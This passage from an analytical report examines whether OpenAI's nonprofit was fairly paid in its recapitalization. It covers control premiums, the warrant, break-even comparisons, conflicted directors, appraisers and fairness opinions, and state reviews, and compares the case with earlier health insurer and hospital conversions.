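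### Adjusting for control and for shares that are hard to sell

Most methods give the price of an ordinary share owned by someone with no say in the business. An appraiser may then add a control premium, the extra amount a buyer pays for the power to run the company. Buyers of listed American companies commonly pay 20 to 40% above the market price. A 30% premium on all the shares of a $500 billion company would be $150 billion.

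The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that control alone should have entitled the nonprofit to 20–40% of the new company, before counting any profit above the caps. That range is reasonable for a charity that sells all its control. But the Foundation still appoints OpenAI's directors, so it was owed payment only for the powers it gave up.

That difference is real, as *Not for Private Gain* notes that other shareholders can now remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. But the difference has no market price. An ordinary buyer pays for control to raise profits, whereas the nonprofit held control to put its mission ahead of profit. The same power might be worth a lot to investors who want to be rid of it, and even more to the public if it prevented one dangerous release.

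The other usual adjustment lowers the value. Appraisers often deduct 10 to 30% for shares that are harder to sell than ones that trade every day. In December 2024 Public Citizen predicted that any shares paid to the nonprofit would come with limits on voting or resale. The $130 billion figure is 26% of $500 billion, with no deduction. A 20% discount would cut it to $104 billion.

This discount matters because the holding is so large. OpenAI was still struggling to fill its $20 billion funding round in December 2026, and Faisal's article, which relays the Financial Times, describes "lots of arm twisting" of existing shareholders. The Foundation's shares are worth more than ten times that amount on paper, so selling even a tenth of them would compete with the company's own fundraising. But the nonprofit's old claim was even harder to sell, so a valuation that discounts the shares it received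 should discount the claim it gave up by at least as much.

### The warrant

The warrant was meant to return some of the extreme gains that the nonprofit lost when the profit caps were removed. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) describes it as additional ownership once the company reaches a valuation milestone. OpenAI explains elsewhere that the share price must increase more than tenfold after 15 years, and that the Foundation receives more shares the further the price is above a set level when the warrant expires.

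A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 16.6% a year. On the earlier assumptions about the March funding round, the share price had slightly more than doubled by November 2026, so just under 12% a year would now be enough. But the condition is harder to meet than it sounds. OpenAI's description refers to the price at expiry, which suggests that the Foundation would earn nothing if the price reached ten times its starting level in 2032 but fell back before expiry. The test also uses the price per share, so every new share raises the company value needed to meet it. That value was originally $5 trillion, and after the March round it was probably closer to $5.8 trillion.

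OpenAI has said only that the Foundation would receive "significant additional equity". In the second quarter of 2026, PitchBook complained that the number of shares was still undisclosed, so investors couldn't calculate how much the warrant might dilute their stakes. The Information, citing a person involved in the discussions, reported in October 2025 that the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI were valued at $5 trillion. Quartz's report on OpenAI's 2025 accounts mentions a loss of $41.55 billion on "convertible interests and warrant liability", but that figure combines several items, and it's unclear whose warrant it includes.

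The $26.8 billion in the tax filing is the best clue so far to the warrant's size, which the option formula can roughly estimate. Suppose the warrant lets the Foundation buy shares at ten times the closing price. Then $26.8 billion would correspond to a warrant over nearly a quarter of OpenAI's existing shares at a volatility of 40%, about a tenth at 60%, and about 7% at 80%.

These terms are puzzling because a warrant of this kind pays only the excess over the set price, so it would be worth nothing at exactly ten times the closing price. A warrant covering a tenth of the shares would pay $500 billion only if the original shares were worth about $10 trillion. For The Information's source to be right about $5 trillion, the Foundation must be able to buy its extra shares for much less than the price that triggers the warrant. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the number of shares and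 the price the Foundation has to pay for them.

### Comparing the old claim with the new one

The formula for the old claim allows a direct comparison. It again uses the invented figure of $1 trillion for K and a 2% share:

| Company's value | Old claim | 26% of the shares | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion | +$120 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.02 trillion | $1.3 trillion | −$2.72 trillion |

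The nonprofit gave up a large part of its winnings in the best case for a far larger payment in the ordinary one. If these are the only two outcomes and p is the probability of the larger one, the exchange breaks even when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

120 × (1 − p) = 2,720 × p

This gives p = 120/2,840, or about 4%. The nonprofit gains from the exchange on average only if the $5 trillion outcome is less likely than that. If the warrant adds $500 billion in that outcome, the loss shrinks to $2.22 trillion and the break-even probability rises to about 5%. If K was $1 trillion, anyone who gave OpenAI a one-in-ten chance of reaching $5 trillion soon after the deal should think the nonprofit was underpaid.

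The result depends heavily on that condition. The 26% shareholding is worth more than the old claim whenever the company is worth less than about 1.3 times K. If K is $1 trillion, the break-even company value is $1.32 trillion, slightly above OpenAI's latest valuation. With a much smaller K, the nonprofit would have lost out on the day of the deal. At a company value of $500 billion, the break-even K is about $378 billion. Schizer's total for the 2023 agreement was $275 billion. One annual increase of 20% would bring that to $330 billion, before adding the claims of later investors. OpenAI has not published the true K, which could have been above or below $378 billion.

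The longer OpenAI takes to reach a given value, the less the old claim is worth at that value, which works in OpenAI's favour. The $4.02 trillion in the table is based on the company reaching $5 trillion while K is still $1 trillion. If K grows by 20% a year and OpenAI pays nothing out, K reaches about $2.5 trillion after five years. The old claim would then be worth about $2.56 trillion at a company value of $5 trillion, and the break-even probability would rise from 4% to nearly 9%. After a little more than seven years, 26% of the shares is worth more than the old claim in both rows of the table. The old claim was therefore valuable mainly if OpenAI grew very fast or its board was willing to pay investors off early.

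Later funding rounds could dilute the new stake. If they cut the Foundation's share from 26% to 20%, it would receive $1 trillion in the large outcome instead of $1.3 trillion. New capital could also have reduced the old residual, by adding to K. The comparison leaves out the value of the control the nonprofit lost, and it assumes that OpenAI would have been worth the same under either structure. OpenAI's case for the deal depends on that last assumption being wrong, since it argued that investors would not fund a capped company on the scale it needed.

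### The dispute over underpayment

Mowshowitz called the recapitalization the greatest theft in human history. Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, thought the final deal had improved governance, but that the change to the profit caps was still an enormous loss, which the warrant only slightly reduced. He had predicted in May 2025 that the nonprofit would get tens of billions of dollars, and he attributed the larger sum to the sharp rise in OpenAI's valuation. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, suggested that OpenAI might be among the worst-performing nonprofits in history because it had voluntarily given so much of the public's entitlement to private investors.

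All three were thinking mostly about the largest outcomes. Korinek's estimates of AGI's value to the world, which range from $1.25 quadrillion to $71 quadrillion, are the basis for Lovely's figure of $30.9 trillion for OpenAI. At that value, with K at $1 trillion, the old claim would pay about $29.9 trillion and the new shares about $8 trillion. If the only alternative is a company worth $500 billion, the exchange is a bad one even when the $30.9 trillion outcome has little more than a half-percent chance, before counting the warrant.

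This argument is hard to dismiss, because OpenAI introduced the caps with such outcomes in mind, and a chance of half a percent is too small to rule out confidently. But relying on it means assuming that governments would let one company collect $30 trillion, that money would still buy what it buys today, and that the charity's last trillion dollars would be as useful as its first.

That last assumption matters. If each doubling of the charity's money did the same amount of good instead, rising from $10 billion to $130 billion would add more good than falling from $4.02 trillion to $1.3 trillion would remove. In the two-outcome example, the exchange would then be worthwhile unless the $5 trillion outcome was more than about 69% likely. A sensible board could have preferred the shares for this reason alone, but that wouldn't show that the price was fair. Fair value depends on what an informed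 buyer would pay for the claim, not on how much risk the seller can bear, so even a cautious seller is entitled to the market price.

OpenAI's main reply came from Altman, who said the caps no longer suited a world with several strong labs. Competition should hold down profits, and it makes any one company less likely to be worth tens of trillions. Anthropic's market value, which is higher than OpenAI's latest valuation, supports this. But OpenAI would have to show that the probability of such a large outcome is below the break-even level, not just that competition reduces it, and it has published no estimate of that probability.

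Altman also said that the change was "not a sale", only a move to a simpler structure. That is a fair description of the paperwork, since no buyer took over the nonprofit's holding, but it doesn't answer the question of price. The nonprofit lost its right to all profit above the caps, and other shareholders can now keep profits that the old contracts would have denied them. OpenAI's own proposal of September 2025 treated that right as something to pay for. Public Citizen described the $100 billion stake as compensation for giving up the capped-profit structure, and objected that it might be too small.

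## Who appraises the stake, and for whom

Two competent appraisers could have disagreed by more than $200 billion about the value of the OpenAI nonprofit's old claim, so it matters who hires the appraiser and who supplies the forecasts. Even one percentage point of the company was worth $5 billion at the $500 billion valuation behind the recapitalization, and any point the nonprofit did not receive went to Microsoft, other investors or OpenAI's employees.

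### People on both sides of the price

Unlike a shareholder, a charity's directors don't lose money if they sell too cheaply, because they own none of what they are selling. They may even benefit from a low price if they go on to lead the new company, which will depend on its investors' goodwill.

Sam Altman was OpenAI's chief executive and a director of the nonprofit, so he was on both sides of the negotiation, as The Decoder pointed out. He had told Congress in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, but he ran a company whose latest funding depended on a restructuring within two years. The other directors faced the same deadline. A year after the restructuring closed, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board, according to the campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card* (2026).

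Managers had a more direct interest. Current and former employees received about 26% of the new company, as much as the Foundation, and the recapitalization removed the cap on what they could earn, according to The National Law Review. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Government, *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). Some of that wealth may predate the deal, and his testimony doesn't show that he influenced the price. But managers write the forecasts that appraisers use, and those with uncapped shares benefit if the charity's old claim is valued low.

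Hospitals had the same problem in the 1990s. A law firm's newsletter, Mid-Atlantic Health Law Topics, suggested that some administrators might want to convert because only a for-profit hospital could give them stock options. *Sustaining the Charitable Mission of Horizon Blue Cross Blue Shield after Conversion* (Tiedemann, Cantor and colleagues, 2003) lists higher executive pay among the reasons nonprofits convert.

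### Four possible appraisers

| Appraiser | Information available | Who pays | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser to the charity's board | Management's forecasts and contracts | The charity | Better deals the board never looked for |
| Adviser to the regulator | What the parties hand over, plus what the state can compel | The state or the parties | Prices that are low, but not low enough to sue over |
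| Court | Documents and sworn testimony from both sides | The litigants | Anything outside the legal claims |
| Auction | What actual buyers offer | The charity and the bidders | Value to the mission that no bidder would pay for |

An auction gives the best evidence of a business's value when several buyers could run it. *Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (1997), a study by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reports the Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) view that open bidding helps a seller find fair market value more accurately.

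OpenAI's board never held an auction. According to Hairsine, board chair Bret Taylor testified that Musk's formal offer surprised him because a purchase by private investors seemed to contradict the spirit of Musk's lawsuit. That is a fair comment on Musk's motives, but a board can learn from a bid it doesn't intend to accept. The nonprofit could also have offered investors 1% of its residual claim while keeping control of OpenAI. The resulting price would have been imperfect, because bidders would have had to guess the terms of the coming restructuring, but it would have come from people risking their own money.

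An adviser hired by a regulator works for the public, but the regulator usually has to decide whether to go to court. It may accept a somewhat low price in return for promises about governance, particularly if it might lose the case. Advisers also have other clients to consider. GAO found that all three hospital companies it studied had used some of the selling hospitals' consultants for unrelated work. A bank that hopes to help sell OpenAI's shares to the public has a reason not to antagonize the company, no matter who hires the bank for the appraisal.

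Courts can compel testimony, but a case often comes after the deal has closed, when the deal is hard to undo. A case also needs a plaintiff with the right to sue, and the judge may resolve it without considering the price.

### What a fairness opinion establishes

Boards often support a decision with a fairness opinion, a letter in which a financial adviser states that the price is fair to one party "from a financial point of view". The adviser estimates a range of values for what the client gives up and checks whether the payment falls within it. If the client receives shares, the adviser must value those too. The adviser normally relies on management's forecasts without auditing them, and offers no view on whether the client could have got more.

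For OpenAI, the range could be very wide. In the earlier option-pricing illustration, the old claim was worth about $40 billion at 40% volatility and $264 billion at 80%. An adviser who thought both assumptions reasonable could have called a payment of either $45 billion or $250 billion fair. The opinion would have protected the nonprofit from the January 2025 figure of $30 billion but done little to help the board choose between the higher prices.

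Fees can make the problem worse because banks often receive much of their fee only if the deal closes, which gives them a reason to find the price acceptable. A flat fee removes that incentive, but banks may still be swayed by the hope of future work.

A Delaware case, *In re Southern Peru Copper* (2011), shows how badly the process can fail. A mining company bought another business from its own controlling shareholder for about $3 billion in stock. A committee of independent directors approved the purchase with advice and a fairness opinion from Goldman Sachs, but the court found that the company had overpaid by more than $1 billion. The court concluded that the committee had tried to justify the controlling shareholder's price instead of testing the alternatives.

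Federal tax law also rewards a careful process. If a charity gives an insider more than it gets back, the insider owes a penalty tax on the excess. But the IRS presumes that the price was reasonable if the charity met three conditions:

- directors with no conflict of interest approved the deal in advance
- they relied on suitable comparisons, such as an independent appraisal or competing bids
- they recorded their reasons at the time

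The IRS can overcome the presumption with strong enough evidence against the comparisons. The rule covers deals with people who have substantial influence over the charity, so it could matter for shares given to OpenAI's top managers but might not apply to an ordinary investor. It does not bind a state attorney general. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it sought this protection. Even if it did, the presumption would show only that the directors had a respectable basis for the price, and a better price could still have been available.

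### Who advised whom at OpenAI

In October 2024, Fortune (2024) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had hired Goldman Sachs and Microsoft had hired Morgan Stanley to help work out how much of the new company Microsoft should own. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) represented Microsoft in the recapitalization.

It is harder to tell who acted for the nonprofit alone. Taylor said the board was consulting "independent financial and legal advisors", according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024), but he didn't name them. Under its December 2024 plan, OpenAI promised the nonprofit shares at a fair valuation determined by independent financial advisers. Goldman's client was "OpenAI", a name that covered both the charity and the business it controlled. An adviser to the whole enterprise can help raise its total value, but the nonprofit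 also needed someone to argue for a larger share for it.

The board seems to have negotiated over both Microsoft's stake and the nonprofit's. In January 2025, The Irish Times' *OpenAI struggles to price Microsoft stake in deal to become for-profit company* described the board as struggling to price Microsoft's stake while holding talks that valued the charitable arm at $30 billion. Public accounts of the deal do not identify a separate committee or negotiator for the nonprofit. Such a committee may have existed, but OpenAI would strengthen its case by naming the members and saying whether Altman took part.

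In its May 2025 letter to California, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the board had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after "serious deliberation". According to the letter, the nonprofit would exchange its existing economic interests for "a substantial equity stake" (quoted in *What OpenAI told California’s attorney general*). An adviser to the nonprofit would have had to value both the existing interests and the new stake.

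Bloomberg Tax's *Delaware AG Seeking Bank to Advise on OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported in May that Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings planned to hire an investment bank to help complete an independent valuation of OpenAI's assets. She chose Moelis & Company and also hired the law firm Pillsbury (2025), which described its role as advising her on behalf of the nonprofit's public beneficiaries. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025) reported that both firms supported Owen Lefkon, the state's director of fraud and consumer protection, in talks with OpenAI. A spokesperson for Jennings told the newspaper that the state rarely intervenes at this level and that such cases usually involve nonprofit hospitals.

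Moelis had the clearest duty of any publicly named adviser to assess the price from the public's side. The Delaware Department of Justice listed fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among Jennings's three aims, along with control and the priority of safety. Its announcement gives no valuation, range or method, and does not reveal whether Moelis thought the final terms were good or merely acceptable.

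The terms improved during the review. On 11 September 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would receive at least $100 billion in shares (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake*, 2025). By closing, the stake had grown from 20% to 26% of the company, at the same valuation. Pressure from Delaware and Moelis could explain the increase. But OpenAI was still negotiating with Microsoft when it made the announcement, and "at least" had left room for a larger stake, so the timing alone doesn't show what caused the increase.

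### What California relied on

California signed its agreement on 27 October 2025, 17 days after OpenAI first gave notice of the transaction. The agreement mentions the price only in paragraph 22, where the California Attorney General (2025) agrees not to object. The earlier paragraphs cover control, safety, headquarters and reporting, but they don't give the size of the nonprofit's stake, the terms of the warrant or the value of the old claim.

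That promise relies on information and representations from OpenAI, including that the deal is "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view to the NFP" (the nonprofit). The wording resembles that of a fairness opinion, which suggests OpenAI may have had one, but the agreement doesn't mention one. "Fair or reasonable" is also a loose test because, read literally, it requires the deal to be only one of the two.

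In paragraph 28, the attorney general states that he is "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI provided and that he knows of no facts that contradict it. California had advisers, whom the agreement mentions in its introductory clauses. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of an interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer with the Not for Private Gain coalition, both attorneys general hired independent financial advisers to confirm that the deal was fair. If so, California's advisers presumably tested OpenAI's figures, but the state did not state its own conclusion about the price.

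There is a good legal reason for California not to certify the price itself. Its promise not to object depends on OpenAI having disclosed all material facts, and the state reserved all its rights. If OpenAI misled the state, California can argue that the promise no longer holds, which would be harder if it had certified the price. But this protects the public only against false or missing information. If OpenAI honestly used a low estimate of the chance of enormous profits, California would have little basis for reopening the deal.

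Paragraph 20 is stronger, but it covers only later changes. California may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in the nonprofit's special voting rights or a move out of the state. If the company sold shares too cheaply in an ordinary funding round, the Foundation's stake would lose value, but the sale would not trigger a review.

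### What the Musk trial revealed about the price

Neither OpenAI nor the states have published a valuation of the exchange, and press accounts of the 2026 trial don't mention one. The trial revealed a figure from the 2019 valuation of the nonprofit's intellectual property, but that valuation was six years old by the recapitalization. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives year-end values from the Foundation's tax filing, but they cover only what the nonprofit held after the deal, not what it had given up.

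Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, David Schizer, testified that OpenAI's nonprofit had given up significant value in 2023 and 2025 without adequately evaluating what it got in return, Piedmont Exedra reported. A lawyer for Microsoft, cross-examining him, pointed out that Schizer couldn't value the company's intellectual property himself. The lawyer also asked whether the nonprofit, with a stake then worth about $200 billion, lacked money for any part of its mission. Schizer replied that it could have had more if the board had done its job.

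John Coates, a Harvard law professor testifying for OpenAI, objected that some of Schizer's opinions lacked quantitative analysis, according to Local News Matters. That objection seriously weakens any claim that the nonprofit was underpaid. It matters less to the claim that the board failed to evaluate the deal, which depends on what the directors did, even if the price happened to be fair. Microsoft's question about need had little to do with fair value, because a charity that already has enough money is still entitled to full payment.

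The court never had to choose between the experts. The judge had left remedies to a second phase, but the jury sided with OpenAI on a threshold issue, and she adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

### How hospitals set and checked their prices

GAO's study examined 14 hospital conversions in six states between 1993 and 1996. Every hospital had a valuation or a fairness opinion, and 13 had hired outside consultants to value them. Appraisers usually multiplied a hospital's recent earnings by a number that reflected its risk and competitive position. Bankers applied multiples from 5 to 10 to six of the hospitals, so one hospital could be valued at twice as much as another with the same earnings.

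Checks on the appraisers were weak. Five hospitals obtained both a valuation and a fairness opinion, but at three of them the same firm supplied both. One of the three, St. Francis in Tennessee, later got a second fairness opinion from another firm as part of the state attorney general's review.

Only four of the 14 hospitals used a formal public request for bids. GAO reports in its summary that eight received more than one bid, but lists seven in its detailed table. Jacksonville Hospital in Alabama considered only Quorum, the company that had managed it for eight years. Some boards turned down the highest offer. The Retreat Hospital in Virginia, for example, accepted $3 million less from a buyer it thought could better address its weaknesses.

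Eight hospitals disclosed their valuation estimates, which can be compared with the prices they accepted:

| Hospital | Estimate ($ million) | Price ($ million) | Bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carolinas | 55–60 | 77.5 | Several |
| Good Samaritan | 140–160 | 176.5 | Several |
| Hilton Head | 19–30 | 31.3 | Several |
| Mary Black | 56 | 61.4 | Several |
| Mercy Baptist | 188–267 | 212.3 | Several |
| The Retreat | 14 | 17.0 | Several |
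| John Randolph | 37 | 53.0 | One |
| Tulane | 120–135 | 165.0 | One |

Seven of the eight hospitals sold for more than their highest estimate. John Randolph and Tulane, in the last two rows, had one bidder each, yet they beat their top estimates by 43% and 22%, while no hospital with several bidders did so by more than 29%. Two hospitals are too few to prove much, but the pattern suggests that the estimates were low. GAO described the estimates as minimum benchmarks for negotiation and did not determine whether any hospital had received fair market value. When a board sells for more than the appraised value, the reason may simply be that the appraiser was cautious.

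### The rules that health conversions produced

None of the six states had a specific conversion law when these hospitals were sold, but attorneys general in five of them used their general powers to review nine of the deals. Nebraska and California passed conversion laws in 1996, according to Health Progress. GAO found that 24 states and the District of Columbia had passed such laws by August 1997.

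Two consumer groups, Community Catalyst and Consumers Union, wrote a model act covering fair market value, conflicts of interest, community involvement and the use of proceeds. In 1998 the National Association of Attorneys General adopted its own model act for health care conversions. It provides for advance notice to the attorney general, public participation and outside experts whose costs the state can recover from the parties. Recovering these costs lets a state with a small budget hire skilled appraisers, as California's Department of Corporations, which then regulated health plans, did in the Blue Cross case.

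California's hospital law requires a public meeting before the attorney general decides, and lets the attorney general charge the nonprofit for expert advice. Paragraph 20 of the OpenAI agreement closely follows that law's wording on costs. New Jersey's 2001 law for health insurers gives clear instructions on where the charitable assets should go but leaves the valuation method to regulators, as Tiedemann and colleagues noted. That flexibility would be useful for an AI lab, because a law that prescribed a multiple of earnings would produce a nonsensical value for a company with large losses. A law for AI labs could leave the method open while requiring an independent appraiser, a public hearing and a published explanation.

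### Whether to publish the appraisal

Most parties refused to give GAO complete contracts or support for their valuations, citing confidentiality agreements, even though GAO was working for Congress. Representative Pete Stark, who had helped request the study, complained of a "lack of candor about deals that have long been struck", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Hospital Deals Made in Secrecy, Agency Says*. Consumers Union had similar trouble in Texas, where five hospital conversions involved $444 million in assets. California Healthline's *Conversions* reported that the group concluded secret negotiations made it "impossible to determine whether purchasers paid a fair price".

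A company in OpenAI's position has reasonable objections to full disclosure. An appraisal could include forecasts of revenue and computing costs, the caps negotiated with each investor and details of the company's contract with Microsoft. Rivals and suppliers could use this information. Publishing the appraisal during negotiations could also hurt the charity by showing the other side the lowest price the charity would accept.

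The second objection disappears once the deal closes, and the first weakens as forecasts age. Public companies also disclose much of this kind of information. When shareholders in a Delaware company vote on a merger, they are generally entitled to a fair summary of their banker's analysis. Publication is more important for a charity's beneficiaries, who have no vote and no other way to object to a poor price.

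Outsiders can also catch mistakes. When the health plan Health Net converted, the foundation this created ended up with three times what the company first offered. Writing for Grantmakers In Health in 2000, Gary Yates and Thomas David, who ran the foundation, credited public scrutiny with much of the increase. They had an interest in praising the process that enriched their foundation, but they were also well placed to know what had happened.

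OpenAI could publish a summary without revealing its product plans or any single investor's contract. It would need to give the total of the capped claims, the range of company values and probabilities the appraiser used, the value placed on lost control, and the number of shares the warrant covers. Outsiders could then check whether the nonprofit's 26% was worth more than its old claim. A state could require the same summary as a condition of not objecting, and let the company withhold sensitive forecasts for perhaps a year. More than a year has passed since the recapitalization, so the case for keeping all of the appraisal secret is weak.

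## What health insurer and hospital conversions show about undervaluation

Enough American health insurers and hospitals have converted from nonprofit to for-profit to provide some evidence on whether charities get fair value. In some insurer conversions in the 1980s, the charity received less than a hundredth of what the business was soon worth. Charities that sold hospitals to commercial chains in the 1990s did much better, and some may have received more than the hospitals were worth.

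### Blue Cross of California

Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved 90% of its assets into WellPoint Health Networks, a for-profit company it had created, and kept 80% of the shares. It called this a "restructuring". The American Prospect described the deal in about 1996, in an article by a co-director of Consumers Union's West Coast office, which had fought the plan. Blue Cross argued that it had not converted, because the nonprofit still existed and owned most of WellPoint, and that it therefore did not have to endow a new charity. The California Department of Corporations approved the plan in December 1992.

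A state legislator, Phil Isenberg, then got Blue Cross to promise at least $5 million a year in charitable donations for 20 years. Later accounts describe this as a $100 million offer, which is the total of the minimum payments. Discounted at 10% a year, those payments were worth only about $43 million at the start.

Gary Mendoza, the next corporations commissioner, reopened the case. In August 1993 he asked Blue Cross how it would meet its charitable duties, and by May 1994 he had made clear that its answers were inadequate. According to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets of Blue Cross and Blue Shield* (2004), he refused the $100 million, and his department hired independent consultants to advise on what the company was worth and how to design the foundations. In September 1994 Blue Cross offered to commit all the nonprofit's assets to charity. It eventually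 transferred more than $3.2 billion in cash and WellPoint shares to two new foundations, The California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

The $100 million offer was 97% below the final amount because Blue Cross and Mendoza disagreed about how much of the nonprofit's 80% stake in WellPoint had to go to independent charities, not because an appraiser made a mistake. WellPoint's shares traded on the stock market, so anyone could estimate what the stake was worth. Mendoza secured all of it for the charities.

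A rising share price may explain part of the increase. WellPoint's general counsel, Tom Gaiser, said the charitable interests were "the beneficiaries of our good performance" in Governing's *Stinging the Blues*, a magazine article from about 2000. How far he was right depends on how much the nonprofit's holding gained between the offer and the final transfer:

| Growth in the holding's value | Gain from bargaining | Gain from the rising price |
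|---|---|---|
| None | $3.1 billion | $0 |
| Doubled | $1.5 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Tripled | about $1.0 billion | about $2.1 billion |

Even if the value tripled, bargaining alone added nearly ten times the original offer. The foundations also received the price gains only because Mendoza had secured the shares for them, since a fixed payment of $100 million would not have grown with WellPoint.

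### Health plans that converted earlier

Other California health plans had become for-profit companies before Blue Cross did. Many health maintenance organizations (HMOs), insurers that provide care through a set network of doctors and hospitals, began as nonprofits, partly because a 1973 federal law reserved its grants for nonprofits. By the mid-1980s, every state except Minnesota allowed for-profit HMOs. In California, for-profit companies' share of the HMO market rose from 16% in 1980 to 65% in 1994.

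The table compares the first figure in each case with a later one. For the first four plans, the later figure is the company's market value, and for the last three it is what charity eventually held or received.

| Insurer | First figure | Later figure | What the later figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PacifiCare | $360,000 (1984) | $45 million (within a year) | Company's value | The American Prospect, about 1996 |
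| Greater Delaware Valley Health Care | $100,000 (1984) | $20 million (1986) | Company's value | Same |
| Group Health Plan of Greater St. Louis | $4 million (1985) | $40 million (1986) | Company's value | Same |
| Family Health Plan | $38 million (at approval) | $135 million (two years later) | Company's value | Same |
| Health Net | $104 million (1991) | $800–900 million (1996) | Foundation's assets | Same |
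| Blue Cross of California | $100 million (about 1994) | $3.2 billion (about 1996) | Transfer to foundations | Community Catalyst, 2004 |
| Georgia Blue Cross | $0 (1996) | $70–80 million (1998) | Legal settlement | Consumer Reports, undated |

The early valuations were so low partly because some regulators counted only tangible property, which for an HMO may be little more than offices and equipment. This left out an HMO's most valuable assets, which are its name, its contracts with doctors and its list of subscribers. The American Prospect argued that regulators should have valued each plan by the profits it could make as a business. Executives often bought shares at the same low valuations, so they gained from the errors.

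Competition raised the price of Health Net's conversion. The plan had nearly 900,000 members when it valued itself at $104 million in 1991, or less than $120 a member. After the Department of Corporations rejected that figure, several competitors made bids, including Blue Cross of California. Health Net turned them all down, but it had to raise its own offer to $300 million in cash plus 80% of the new company's shares. The cash alone was nearly three times the first valuation. Most of the later rise to $800–900 million probably came from the shares, so that rise doesn't measure how far off the original appraisal was.

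Thirty-three Health Net executives bought the other 20% of the shares for $1.5 million. By April 1996 those shares were worth about $315 million, or 210 times as much. This windfall exaggerates how cheaply the executives bought the business. At their price, all the shares together were worth $7.5 million. If the company itself had to pay the $300 million, the business was worth $307.5 million before that payment. Had the business then doubled in value, all the shares would have been worth $315 million, or 42 times their original price. A 210-fold gain implies that the value of the business rose to about six times $307.5 million, and some of that increase could have come from growth after the sale.

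### When charity at first received nothing

Georgia passed a law in 1995 that made it easier for the state's Blue Cross plan to convert. Regulators approved the conversion in 1996 without assessing what the plan owed to charity, according to Consumer Reports' *Some Examples of Decisions by Courts and Regulators*. Nine consumer groups brought a class action in 1997, and in July 1998 the company agreed to put $70 million to $80 million into a new foundation.

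The settlement shows that the charitable claim was worth something, but not how much, because both sides would have considered their chances in court as well as the value of the company. Before the settlement, The American Prospect predicted that Georgia executives and investors would receive a windfall of "hundreds of millions of dollars". If that meant at least $200 million, the settlement recovered no more than 40% of it. But the prediction came from an advocate and is not an appraisal.

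Regulators in Kentucky and Ohio also approved Blue Cross mergers without protecting charitable assets. In 1999, Kentucky's attorney general recovered $45 million and Ohio's recovered $28 million. As in Georgia, the failure came before any appraisal, because nobody had asked what the charity should receive.

Colorado's conversion is better evidence about price because several insurers wanted to buy the state's Blue Cross plan. Community Catalyst reports that Anthem, another insurer, first agreed to set aside at least $100 million for a foundation. After a rival promised $155 million, Anthem matched it and won approval in November 1999. Anthem's original minimum was about 35% below what the foundation received.

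The final price may still have been too low. Blue Cross had agreed to pay Anthem $6 million if it pulled out, plus half of anything extra a higher bidder paid. WellPoint offered $266 million for the company, $111 million more than Anthem, so Blue Cross would have owed Anthem about $62 million if it had accepted. WellPoint withdrew when Blue Cross would not say whether it would enforce those terms. But WellPoint had promised the foundation only $10 million more than Anthem had, so the $111 million difference doesn't measure the charity's loss.

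### Hospital prices and buyers' returns

Hospitals are easier to price than HMOs were in the 1980s, since they have valuable buildings, a record of earnings and many potential buyers. Sloan, Taylor and Conover (2000), in *Hospital Conversions*, studied ten changes of hospital ownership in North and South Carolina. They estimated the return each buyer could expect and compared it with the buyer's cost of capital, which is the return that investors and lenders require. The price is fair if the two are equal, too low if the expected return is higher, and too high if it is lower.

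Seven of the ten deals had for-profit buyers. The returns below are adjusted for inflation and cover 30 years. The last column shows the returns if the buyer cut costs by 20% more than in the study's main forecast.

| Hospital | Year | Buyer's return | Cost of capital | Return with extra cost cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piedmont | 1981 | 9.4% | 6.3% | Not calculated |
| Upstate | 1984 | 6.7% | about 8% | Not calculated |
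| Byerly | 1995 | 1.8% | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| Hilton Head | 1995 | −1.8% | 6.8% | 4.6% |
| Providence | 1995 | 9.4% | 7.7% | 12.2% |
| Cape Fear | 1996 | 0.6% | 5.9% | 5.4% |
| Mary Black | 1996 | −0.5% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

Five of the seven buyers paid more than projected earnings could justify. Two of the hospitals, Piedmont and Upstate, had belonged to county governments. Private charities had owned the other five, and four of those charities received more than their hospitals were worth by this measure. Even with the extra cost cuts, none of the buyers of those four hospitals earned its cost of capital, though Mary Black's buyer came close.

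The biggest bargains went to nonprofit and public buyers. Wake County in North Carolina transferred its hospital system to a nonprofit on terms that implied a return of 253% a year for the buyer. The county wanted to guarantee care for poor patients without selling to a for-profit company, and it seems to have given up a lot of money to do so. A public hospital authority leased Cleveland Regional Medical Center on terms that implied a return of 196% a year.

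These results depend on long forecasts. For most of the hospitals, Sloan and colleagues had no earnings data from after the sale, so they projected earnings using profit trends at hospitals in Tennessee. They also acknowledged that the buyer of the Hilton Head hospital may have been counting on a planned retirement community for 40,000 people, which their forecast left out. Ten deals in two states are too few to support a national conclusion, but they don't support the idea that commercial chains routinely underpaid for charity hospitals.

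### Comparing nonprofit and for-profit hospitals

Gertler and Kuan (2004), in *Are Nonprofits Efficient?*, used an investment bank's data to study 135 hospital sales between 1990 and 2000. At first sight, charities did badly. For-profit buyers paid $0.58 per dollar of a nonprofit hospital's assets, 54% less than the $1.27 they paid per dollar of a for-profit hospital's assets.

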